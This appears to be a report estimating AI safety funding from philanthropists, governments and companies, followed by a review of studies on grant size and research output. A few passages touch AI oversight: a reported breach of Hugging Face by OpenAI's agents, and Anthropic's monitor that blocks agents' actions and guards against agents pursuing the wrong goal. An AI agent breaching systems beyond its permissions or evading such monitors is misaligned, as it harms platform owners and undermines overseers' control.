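| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
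| Manifund | Open grant-making platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors share the cost of grants | None | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation | None | $4 million |

These funders gave about $540 million in 2025. The other two, which are small, would add around $13 million a year.

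The Coefficient figure is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 184 of the 226 grants. The other fund covers global catastrophic risks, so some of its grants may be only partly about AI. But the sum leaves out any grants that Coefficient has not published.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total slightly overstates its spending on AI because it includes grants to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts the fund's 89 recipients by subject and attributes $29 million of the total of about $34 million, or 86 per cent, to AI.

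The zero for the OpenAI Foundation looks right. According to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, the foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of it went to 208 American non-profits, mainly for community work and wider access to the benefits of AI.

Manifund's *Trace* compiles publicly available information on AI safety grants into one database. It is the closest philanthropic equivalent to a government award database, but no law requires every donor to supply the details that NSF publishes.

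### Why another estimate is less than half as large

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new money could reach the field over the next decade, starting from a 2025 total of $0.22 billion for "strict AI safety". Chuzeville also equates $326 million with about 1.5 times that total, which implies a 2025 figure of about $217 million.

The gap between this figure and $540 million is most likely due to the "strict" definition, which excludes many grants in the bulletin, such as those for training programmes, general AI policy or biosecurity. The two totals would agree if 40 per cent of the bulletin's $540 million met that definition. Double counting cannot explain the gap, because Coefficient's public grants alone come to nearly twice Chuzeville's total.

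### How firm are the plans for 2026?

The bulletin's expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. They are a mixture of plans and extrapolations.

The $1 billion figure for Coefficient's planned spending comes from a staff member's post. By the summer, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had listed only 46 grants for the year, which would total about $80 million at the 2025 average grant size. Coefficient probably publishes grants some time after it makes them, but the plan can't yet be confirmed from the list.

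Longview's $350 million is less certain. Its website listed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, and the bulletin doubled the difference to estimate the total for 2026. But Longview also reported directing over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 amount. Those two years could account for almost all of the $89 million, leaving little for 2018 to 2023. The website may therefore have been out of date in December, in which case some of the apparent growth in 2026 happened earlier.

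The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so a narrow count of safety spending would include only part of it. 理财随手记 reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in the first eight months of the year but had paid out only hundreds of millions.

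Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Bradley Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

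In Chuzeville's main scenario, money for strict AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. Chuzeville estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 amount. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, gives a more optimistic estimate that the field could use 70 to 85 per cent of a budget of $1 billion to $2 billion, limited mainly by a shortage of researchers.

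This money depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10 per cent and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that older donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hit several of the largest funders at once. It would affect government budgets less directly, but those depend on politics, as NSF's cancelled grants showed.

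### What foundations pay for

Public funders mostly fund research projects at universities and contractors. Foundations also fund the organisations and people around the research. Coefficient, for example, funds courses, mentoring, events, shared offices and career advice, and gives career grants to people who want to move into the field. It promises decisions on those grants within six weeks, whereas NSF aims to decide on proposals within six months.

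Public and philanthropic funders also differ in how they treat policy work. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches for AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run in collaboration with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safer. Researchers, writers and meeting organisers can apply. By contrast, federal grant rules forbid American recipients from spending the money on lobbying.

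Foundations can also pay for work that would not suit a public call for proposals. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A university team with a three-year NSF grant would find it hard to drop its planned research to do this.

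Public and philanthropic funding overlap. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, so its grants resemble NSF's more than most philanthropic grants do, and some British public money has gone to independent researchers and non-profits. A funder who wants to know whether philanthropy already covers a subject needs to look at the individual grants, because a $400 million total for "AI safety" is not necessarily all for technical research.

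### Estimating what companies spend

No AI company appears to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. Accounting rules require a listed company to report its research and development costs, but not to separate safety research from the rest. The Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai had to release detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, used these accounts to divide the companies' costs into research computing, computing for customers, staff and other costs, but none of these categories isolates safety.

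Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, but that duty does not set a safety budget. Google DeepMind has no separate budget line for safety research, according to *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page from the same wiki as *Safety Spending at Scale*.

Estimates therefore start from staff and computing:

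safety spending = safety staff × yearly cost per person + safety computing

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests around 300 people. A reasonable range for the cost of employing each is $0.5 million to $1.5 million a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's staff costs at $2.9 billion in 2025, or almost $1.5 million per person if the company employed an average of 2,000 people.

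The best evidence on computing comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which puts safety research at about 6 per cent of computing in one week of July. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Six per cent of the research computing spending is $0.25 billion, and 6 per cent of the total is $0.41 billion.

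These numbers give a low and a high estimate for the three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 × $0.5 million = $0.15 billion | 300 × $1.5 million = $0.45 billion |
| Safety computing, 2025 | $0.12 billion | 3 × $0.41 billion = $1.22 billion |
| **Total, 2025** | **$0.3 billion** | **$1.7 billion** |
| Safety computing, 2026 | $1.0 billion | 3 × $1.63 billion = $4.9 billion |
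| **Total, 2026** | **$1.1 billion** | **$5.3 billion** |

The low estimate for 2025 assumes that Anthropic's safety share was half its later level and that the other two companies spent almost nothing on safety computing. The high estimate assumes that each of the other two spent as much as Anthropic. For 2026, both estimates use the full 6 per cent and multiply Anthropic's computing costs by four, the yearly growth rate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both keep staff costs the same, which is probably too cautious.

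The computing share is the weakest part of the calculation. It covers only Anthropic for one week, and Anthropic decided what to classify as safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. A company could therefore have many safety researchers and still report a small share. It could also double its safety computing bill without adding people or ideas.

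Companies also support outside researchers, but not always with cash. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for the lab's training service.

### Should work that improves products count?

Anthropic has a system that checks the actions AI agents are about to take on its own computers and can block them. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. The system protects against agents that pursue the wrong goal, but it also lets the company use agents for ordinary work with less risk of expensive accidents. Analysts might therefore count its whole cost as safety spending, only the cost of the research that produced it, or nothing.

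Such work should count when measuring total safety effort, on the argument that it reduces harm whatever the company's motive. But that total is a poor guide to how much public money the field needs, because companies would probably fund this work anyway. Some of the work could also make AI systems more powerful, which matters to people who think faster progress is itself dangerous.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, with its purpose and the data and model it used, and then classify it as capabilities work or something else. The log is intended for verifying agreements to slow AI development, but it could also be used to measure safety budgets. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the error could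 be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

The overlap also matters in economic theory. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. One of the simple rules that Gan tested commits the company to a fixed division before anyone knows how well safety research will work. This rule has little downside unless the safety research also advances capabilities.

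### Counting the same money twice

Joint funding makes it easy to count a dollar more than once. Suppose a foundation gives $5 million to a government agency, which adds $15 million and awards $20 million to researchers. The agency reports $20 million and the foundation reports $5 million. Adding the two gives $25 million, although researchers received only $20 million.

How to count joint funding depends on the comparison. An analyst comparing who paid should count $15 million as public and $5 million as philanthropic, but one comparing who chose the projects may count all $20 million as public. The same problem arises with NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and with company donations to Britain's Alignment Project.

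Adding recipients' figures to funders' figures creates a second overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces money for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. The first three are already in the table of philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund, so that fund's share could count as company money. The $30 million is the total committed in 2025, and FAR.AI describes goals up to 2028, so it probably won't spend it all in one year.

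Lightcone Commons is designed to let donors jointly fund the same projects. Its early backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient. Its planned $20 million for 2026 could therefore be counted twice, the second time under a donor's name. Such overlaps hardly change the philanthropic total for 2025, because Coefficient alone provided about three-quarters of it. They matter more for small subjects, where one joint programme may provide most of the money.

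### The three on one footing

The table below compares spending in 2025, in dollars, with multi-year programmes divided evenly over their length and pounds converted at $1.35.

| Source | Safety of advanced AI | All trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | $0.03–0.06 billion | $0.2–1.2 billion |
| Philanthropists | $0.2–0.55 billion | The same, plus grants for fairness, privacy and similar subjects |
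| Companies | $0.3–1.7 billion | Probably well over $1 billion |

Most of the narrow government figure is British. ARIA's Safeguarded AI accounts for $23 million a year, and the UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants add about $5 million. The generative AI projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems add perhaps $1 million. Including the institute's own staff and computing might double the total. *Safety Research & Resources*, another page from the wiki, lists $100 million for the institute since 2023, or about $33 million a year if that covers three years. The Alignment Project adds little to the 2025 figure because its applicants were still writing full proposals that autumn. The figure leaves out defence contracts, whose amounts are mostly unknown.

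The broad estimate of government spending starts from the $3.6 billion that the OECD found for AI research of all kinds in 2019. If the share for trustworthiness was 10 to 15 per cent, as in NSF's computing directorate, trustworthiness research received $360 million to $540 million. The share may have been nearer 5 per cent, or $180 million, because the total includes many medical projects that only use AI. But if total AI funding continued to grow by 15 per cent a year, it reached $8.3 billion in 2025, and a 15 per cent share for trustworthiness would be $1.2 billion.

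The OECD cites a conservative American estimate that businesses spend $9 billion a year on AI research. If they devoted the same 10 to 15 per cent to trustworthiness as NSF does, that would be $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion, but nobody has measured whether their share is that large. The $9 billion estimate also predates the chatbot boom. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent $7 billion on research computing and staff.

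Governments clearly spent the least under the narrow definition. Under the broad one, they may have spent more than philanthropists, whose giving outside advanced AI is missing from the bulletin. If half of the companies' safety work is excluded because it mainly improves products, their range falls to about $0.15–0.85 billion, and philanthropists may have spent more than companies.

Mixing definitions can produce much larger ratios. *Safety Research & Resources* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between investment in capabilities and in safety. It compares more than $100 billion of company spending with about $10 million of public safety research, which gives that ratio but leaves out philanthropic funding and the companies' own safety work. If safety research takes 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing, everything else takes about 16 times as much.

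The narrow gap between government and philanthropic spending had probably widened by 2026. Philanthropists planned to give $1.8 billion, while the Alignment Project's grants are worth about $36 million, including private money, and DARPA's AI Forge might add several million more.

### How large is an average award?

Dividing each funder's total by its number of awards gives very different averages:

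| Funder or programme | Total ÷ awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $400 million ÷ 226 | $1.8 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $10.9 million ÷ 11 | $990,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million ÷ 60 | £450,000 (about $610,000) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $35 million ÷ 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million ÷ 27 | $370,000 |
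| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | £4 million ÷ 20 | £200,000 (about $270,000) |
| Manifund, 2025 | $6 million ÷ 234 | $26,000 |

A few very large grants can raise an average well above what most recipients get. Redwood's $36 million equals about 20 average Coefficient grants. The £200,000 figure for the Systemic Safety Grants was the maximum, so the true average is the same or lower.

The awards also fund different things. A Coefficient grant may cover a whole organisation's running costs, while an NSF award pays for one project, often shared by several universities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average is per organisation, and Manifund's small grants often go to individuals or new projects.

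The order also changes when grants are compared by annual funding. A Safe Learning-Enabled Systems project that receives $990,000 over three or four years gets roughly $250,000 to $330,000 a year. An average Alignment Project grant is smaller in total, but at the default length of one year it provides about twice as much per year.

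## Do larger grants produce more research per dollar?

Larger grants usually don't produce more research per dollar, as far as anyone has been able to measure. Researchers with more money tend to publish more, but in most studies their output grows more slowly than their funding, so each added dollar yields less than the one before (diminishing returns). This matters to funders dividing a fixed budget. The money in one average Coefficient Giving grant in 2025 could have funded about 70 awards of Manifund's average size. But most of the evidence compares researchers who differ in more than their funding, and it measures research by counting papers and citations.

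### A simple model of grant size

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, relate a researcher's scientific impact to funding with a short formula:

impact = *a* × *F*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *F* is the funding, *a* reflects how productive the researcher is with a given sum, and *b* is the elasticity, the percentage change in impact that goes with a 1 per cent change in funding. Doubling the money doubles the impact if *b* is 1 and more than doubles it if *b* is above 1, which could happen if people in a large team help one another. If *b* is between 0 and 1, returns diminish, so doubling the money less than doubles the impact.

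With *b* = 0.5, impact grows with the square root of funding. A budget of $1 million then gives:

one grant of $1 million: *a* × √1,000,000 = 1,000*a*

ten grants of $100,000: 10 × *a* × √100,000 ≈ 3,162*a*

The ten smaller grants have about 3.2 times the impact of the large one. In general, splitting a grant among *n* equally productive researchers multiplies the impact by *n*<sup>1−*b*</sup>. The gain shrinks as *b* approaches 1, and with *b* = 0.9, ten grants would have only 26 per cent more impact than one.

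In this model, better researchers should get more money, but the best researcher should not get all of it. Total impact is highest when an extra dollar would add equally much wherever it went, which happens when each researcher's funding is proportional to *a*<sup>1/(1−*b*)</sup>. With *b* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a researcher who gets twice as much out of any given sum should receive four times as much money.

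### Adding a minimum cost

Taken literally, the formula favours ever smaller grants whenever *b* is below 1. A thousand grants of $1,000 would have ten times the impact of ten grants of $100,000, although $1,000 does not pay a doctoral student for a month. A minimum cost removes this absurdity. The extension below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and Fortin and Currie did not propose it. Let *F*<sub>0</sub> be the sum a project needs before it can produce anything:

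impact = *a* × (*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup> for grants above *F*<sub>0</sub>, and zero otherwise

Impact per dollar is this amount divided by *F*. It peaks where its derivative is zero, which gives

*b* × (*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*−1</sup> ÷ *F* = (*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup> ÷ *F*²

Multiplying both sides by *F*² and dividing by (*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*−1</sup> leaves *bF* = *F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>, so the best size is

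*F* = *F*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *b*)

If a project needs $150,000 to get started and *b* is 0.5, the best grant is $150,000 ÷ 0.5 = $300,000. A funder with $3 million would then get these results:

| Grant size | Number of grants | Total impact (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 20 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 15 | 87 |
| $300,000 | 10 | 100 |
| $600,000 | 5 | 87 |
| $1 million | 3 | 71 |
| $3 million | 1 | 44 |

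Grants of twice the best size lose 13 per cent of the impact, while grants of half the best size lose all of it. A funder who is unsure of the minimum cost is therefore safer making grants too large than too small. The best size also depends heavily on *b*. With the same minimum cost and *b* = 0.8, it would be $750,000.

### What 19 studies found

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large sums to few researchers or smaller sums to many. Of these, 24 had data on funding size and research performance, and 19 of the 24 covered the size of grants. In 17 of those 19, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no detectable difference, or brought flat or diminishing returns above some threshold.

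The 17 studies have different implications for a funder. One sorted 227 American biology projects into nine funding levels, $400,000 apart, and found no significant difference in citation impact between them. If that is right, most of the extra money produced no measurable gain in citation impact. Another compared heart, lung and blood research grants from the 2009 economic stimulus, with a median of $1.03 million, to ordinary grants with a median of $1.87 million. Both kinds had similar citation impact per million dollars. Such roughly constant returns give a funder no reason to prefer either size.

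The other two of the 19 studies found gains from larger grants. Katz and Matter (2017) reported that the best-funded NIH grant holders published more papers, collected more citations and appeared more often in the most prestigious journals. Yan and colleagues (2018) found that papers with more funding in core journals from seven fields received considerably more citations. Neither study tested whether the gains shrank at higher amounts. Their findings do not contradict the other 17 studies, because a researcher who receives three times the money and publishes twice as many papers produces more in total but less per dollar.

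The evidence varies in quality. Ten of the 24 studies with data correlated money with output without adjusting for other factors, such as a researcher's age or field. In one of the more careful studies, Fedderke and Goldschmidt (2015) matched holders of South Africa's well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who did not hold one, and found that each additional paper from the chair holders cost 22 times as much.

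### Evidence from Canada

Fortin and Currie tested their formula on 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All had won grants in 2002 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). For each researcher they counted papers over four years, citations to those papers, citations to the most-cited paper, and papers among roughly the top 5 per cent in the field. They plotted the logarithm of each measure against the logarithm of funding, which makes the formula a straight line with slope *b*.

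The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 1.14. Seven of the 12 main estimates were clearly below 1, indicating diminishing returns. The other five, including all three for total citations, were statistically compatible with constant returns. Diminishing returns were clearest for the number of highly cited papers, whereas one would expect the opposite if large grants were the way to produce major discoveries. Funding explained only 3 to 28 per cent of the differences in researchers' success.

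Because luck and talent matter so much, funding two researchers with average grants can produce a more cited best paper than giving one researcher twice the average grant. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to receive 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of one researcher with an average grant. But on average, it received 14 per cent fewer citations than the most cited paper by either of two researchers with average grants.

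Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose funding rose from 2002–2005 to 2006–2009 did not, on average, increase their impact. Researchers who also held grants from the national health research council, which were typically much larger, were no more productive than those who did not.

These were small grants, however, and the smallest ones lowered the slopes. In animal biology and chemistry, output hardly changed with funding below about C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year. Without the grants below this threshold, the slopes for papers were 0.98 and 1.12, which is close to constant returns. The sample was too small to establish that the threshold is real.

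In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) analysed far more data, covering 12,720 Quebec researchers and C$8.1 billion in grants from more than 900 organisations between 1998 and 2012. They divided each grant equally among the people named on the application. Across health, social science, and natural science and engineering, the slopes were between 0.08 and 0.32, which would mean very steep diminishing returns.

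A few extreme cases strongly affected that result. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, who made up between 2 and 4 per cent of the researchers, the slope for papers in natural science and engineering rose from 0.32 to 0.92. For papers among the 10 per cent most cited in that field, it rose from 0.24 to 1.22, so returns went from strongly diminishing to increasing. About a fifth of the researchers had no funding, and because zero has no logarithm, the slopes also depend partly on the small number used in its place.

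The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In natural science and engineering, these 20 received on average 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about five times as many papers. Mongeon and colleagues found many deans and heads of department among them. Such people may lend their names to applications while others do the research, in which case the data would list the money under one person and some of the papers under another.

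With the outliers removed, output in most cases rose quickly with funding up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that. In natural science and engineering, output began to fall at around C$300,000 a year. Mongeon and colleagues do not present either figure as an ideal grant size.

### Thresholds in American medical research

In 2010, Jeremy Berg, then director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, published an analysis of 2,938 investigators funded by the institute. He compared their grant money for 2006 with the number of papers they published from 2007 to mid-2010. NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* gives the correlation as 0.14, so funding accounted for only about 2 per cent (0.14 squared) of the variation in the number of papers. Output rose only modestly as funding increased beyond $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and fell above about $750,000.

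Comparing investigators by number of grants gave a slightly different result. Those with one NIH grant produced a median of 11.5 papers and those with two produced 23.5, so the second grant seemed to add about as many papers as the first. A third grant added far fewer.

Doyle and colleagues (2015) found a much higher threshold. In their study of 1,755 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health, returns diminished above about $4.5 million. Much of the gap between this figure and Berg's $750,000 arises because Berg added up a researcher's direct costs for one year, whereas Doyle and colleagues used the total value of a single grant. Spread over five years, $4.5 million is $900,000 a year, and the two thresholds are closer still if that total includes the university's overheads.

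Michael Lauer, who was in charge of NIH's grants to outside researchers, found diminishing returns to grant support among 71,936 grant holders. In response to this kind of evidence, NIH proposed in 2017 to cap how much grant support one person could hold and to spend the savings on early- and mid-career researchers. After strong objections, it dropped the cap and set money aside for those researchers instead.

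Calling Bullshit, a website by the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West about misleading uses of data, attributes part of the problem to NIH's graph, which had logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a graph, returns diminish only where the slope is below 1, but a curve that flattens can look like diminishing returns even if its slope stays above 1. For example, a curve whose slope falls from 2 to 1.2 flattens visibly, but doubling the money still more than doubles the output at every point.

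### More papers, lower average quality

The studies described so far mostly compare one researcher with another. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, compares the same researchers across years when they had more or less money. This removes the effect of lasting differences in talent or persistence. The paper uses confidential accounts from a small, highly selective American university, covering 240 professors and 1,544 grants from 2000 to 2010.

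Mairesse and colleagues also used the accounts to link papers to grants without relying on acknowledgements. They counted a paper towards a grant if the grant had paid a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who co-wrote the paper with the professor.

A 10 per cent increase in a professor's total funding was associated with about 3.3 per cent more papers. But the average impact factor of the journals they appeared in, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles, fell by about 1.1 per cent. At these rates, doubling a professor's funding would bring 26 per cent more papers, in journals with a 7 per cent lower average impact factor. The number of papers weighted by impact factor would rise by about 16 per cent. Mairesse and colleagues, unlike Berg, found no level of funding at which the number of papers began to fall, although few of their professors had more than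 $1 million a year.

They attribute the loss of quality partly to how funding is divided, because each grant brings its own reports and pressure to publish. In their simulation, a professor with $500,000 a year published 2.9 papers with two equal grants and 4.5 with five, but average quality was lower with five. When one grant supplied 95 per cent of the money, the professor published 3.4 papers, and their average impact factor was almost 80 per cent higher than with two equal grants.

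Most of the literature does not separate how much money one person receives from how many grants it is divided into. A funder can limit a person's total funding and still provide it in a single grant. Evidence that well-funded people produce less per dollar is therefore not evidence that a given person does better with several small awards.

The table shows what the estimates for papers would imply for a funder who splits one grant between two equally productive researchers, if there were no minimum cost. Two of the figures come from older studies. Mongeon and colleagues cite the one for American bioscientists, and Mairesse and colleagues cite the one for scientists who applied to an Italian biotechnology programme.

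| Researchers | Elasticity of papers | Extra papers from splitting the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 374 Canadian scientists, by field | 0.39 to 0.84 | 12% to 53% |
| Quebec researchers, by field | 0.19 to 0.32 | 60% to 75% |
| Quebec researchers without outliers, by field | 0.40 to 0.92 | 5% to 51% |
| 720 American bioscientists | 0.75 | 19% |
| Italian biotechnology applicants | 0.6 | 32% |
| 240 professors at one American university | 0.33 | 59% |

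Every estimate is below 1, but the gain from splitting ranges from trivial to very large.

### Studies since 2020

*How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) studied the largest programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation, which raised its average grant from 350,000 yuan in 2010 to 590,000 in 2011. It compared 739 projects from 2011 in physics, geography and management with the most productive projects of similar cost and team size. The most productive grant size in physics was about 600,000 yuan, somewhat less than the field's average grant. In geography it was between 657,000 and 713,000 yuan, somewhat more than the average. Management projects would have gained more from extra people than from extra money.

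The differences between fields are more useful than the exact amounts, because the programme's grants were all of similar size. The largest physics grant in the sample was less than twice the smallest, so the study cannot show what effect a grant of 3 million yuan would have. Duan also left out projects that produced no papers, so the results cannot show whether grant size affects the chance of producing none.

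Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, looked at new ideas instead of citations. They took 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and searched the recipients' papers for "emerging keywords", the 5 per cent of medical index terms whose use was growing fastest at the time. Researchers with larger grants used more of these terms, but grants of less than 5 million yen in total (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) gave the best results per yen.

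The study also identified terms that spread widely over the next ten years, including some connected with Nobel prizes. The average number of these terms per researcher in the first three years rose with grant size up to 50 million yen and then fell. However, the study counts only the lead researcher's papers, and large grants usually support several other groups, so the results make large grants look less productive than they are.

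Other recent work looks at whole universities. According to *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grants* (2022), the top 20 per cent of institutions won about 82 per cent of awards for research shared between institutions, and impact per dollar was lower at the institutions with the most awards. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* argues that returns diminish at every level, from single grants to groups of American states. These results relate only loosely to grant size, because a university can have large total funding simply by employing many people with ordinary grants.

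Funders have not obviously followed the advice to spread money across more grants. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, August 2026) reported that NSERC's total funding had grown since 2001 while the number of projects had declined, especially after 2017. The average project therefore receives more money than before. Some of that increase must be due to inflation, and the study does not measure whether the research improved.

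### Papers that would have appeared anyway

Most of these studies divide all of a researcher's publications, including papers that would have appeared without the grant, by the money the researcher received. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss grants, cites an estimate that winning an NIH grant led to about one additional paper over the next five years. Mairesse and colleagues give the same estimate as a 7 per cent increase.

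Counting papers that researchers would have published without the grant can make returns appear to diminish when they don't. For example, a researcher who would publish five papers without a grant, and one more for every $100,000 received, would publish six with a $100,000 grant and 15 with a $1 million grant. The small grant seems to yield six papers per $100,000 and the large one only 1.5. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a line through these two points has a slope of 0.4, in the middle of the published estimates.

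If each of ten researchers publishes five papers without a grant and one more for every $100,000 received, the way $1 million is divided among them doesn't affect the total. With $100,000 each, they publish 60 papers. If one researcher gets all the money, that researcher publishes 15 and the other nine publish 45, which also makes 60. The average return per dollar is four times as high on a small grant, but the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar adds, is the same at every grant size. Funders need to know the marginal return, but most of the studies report something closer to the average.

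The problem is worst where small grants went to many people and the analysts counted all the recipients' papers, as in the Japanese study. Fortin and Currie also did not separate NSERC-funded papers from others. The problem affects Mairesse and colleagues' results less, because they linked papers to grants through the people each grant paid.

### Who gets the large grants

Selection also distorts these comparisons, because review panels try to give the most money to the most capable researchers. Calling Bullshit concludes that a curve fitted to data from different researchers does not reliably predict what would happen if a funder changed those researchers' budgets.

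That is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not clearly favour large grants. When abler researchers receive more money, the measured slope is usually too high because it combines the effects of money and ability. In the extreme case, if a funder follows the simple model's rule and gives researchers who are twice as productive four times as much money, impact rises in exact proportion to funding across the group. The measured slope is then 1, even though the true *b* for each person is 0.5. The data from the American university fit this pattern. The elasticity for papers was 0.44 when Mairesse and colleagues compared different professors and 0.33 when they compared professors with themselves.

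Selection can also make large grants look less productive than they would be if active researchers held them. Quebec's deans had large grants but also other demands on their time. Panels may reward people for what they achieved ten or twenty years earlier, and Mongeon and colleagues suggest that very large grants may be more of an honour than a tool.

Research also costs more in some fields than in others. A chemist who needs an expensive instrument may publish as often as a theorist who needs only a laptop. If a study compares them directly, the chemist's grant looks wasteful, even though the chemist could not have done the work with a smaller one. Comparing researchers within a field, as Fortin and Currie did, reduces this error, but costs vary within fields too.

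### What papers and citations leave out

Citation counts favor work that other researchers notice quickly. Aagaard and colleagues point out that standard measures may be biased against novel research, and suspect that they therefore understate the benefits of spreading funding more widely. The Japanese results are consistent with this: small grants did well on a measure designed to detect new ideas.

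These data also undercount some of what large grants produce. If a laboratory builds a database that a thousand other groups use, most of the resulting papers are credited to those groups. The data omit training too. Fortin and Currie expect the number of students to track funding closely, even where the number of papers does not.

The costs that grants cover also differ between countries. Canada pays for major equipment through a separate foundation, whose funding Mongeon and colleagues left out of their data. Japanese grants do not pay the lead researcher's salary, while American ones can. A small grant looks very productive when another source pays for the laboratory and the professor's salary. If a funder's grants have to cover those costs, the minimum workable grant is larger, and the most productive size is likely to be larger too.

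The review by Aagaard and colleagues covers 92 papers, 44 of which deal with medicine. Half of the 24 studies with data concern the United States or Canada. Aagaard and colleagues think many of the general lessons hold elsewhere, "with caution", but note that the thresholds vary considerably by field and country. None of the studies described here is about AI safety, so their dollar figures in particular may not apply to it.

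### The case for concentration

The arguments for large grants are stronger than the average results suggest, because several of them concern research that small grants cannot pay for. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* mentions telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases. In terms of the illustration above, such projects have a very high minimum cost, and average results from ordinary laboratories don't show whether they are worthwhile.

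Another argument for larger grants is that a group needs a critical mass before its members can learn from one another and take on ambitious problems. This is plausible, but the critical mass may be small. Several studies in the review by Aagaard and colleagues found that productivity was highest in teams averaging about five to eight people. That supports grants large enough to pay for a team of that size, but gives little reason to make them much larger.

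Large grants can also offer stability. A group that knows it can pay its staff for years can recruit better people and attempt projects that may fail. This benefit comes from the length of the grant as much as its size, so a funder could provide it through modest annual payments over a long period, or by replacing several of a researcher's grants with one. NIGMS has taken the second approach since it announced a pilot scheme in 2014, and the results on quality from Mairesse and colleagues support the idea.

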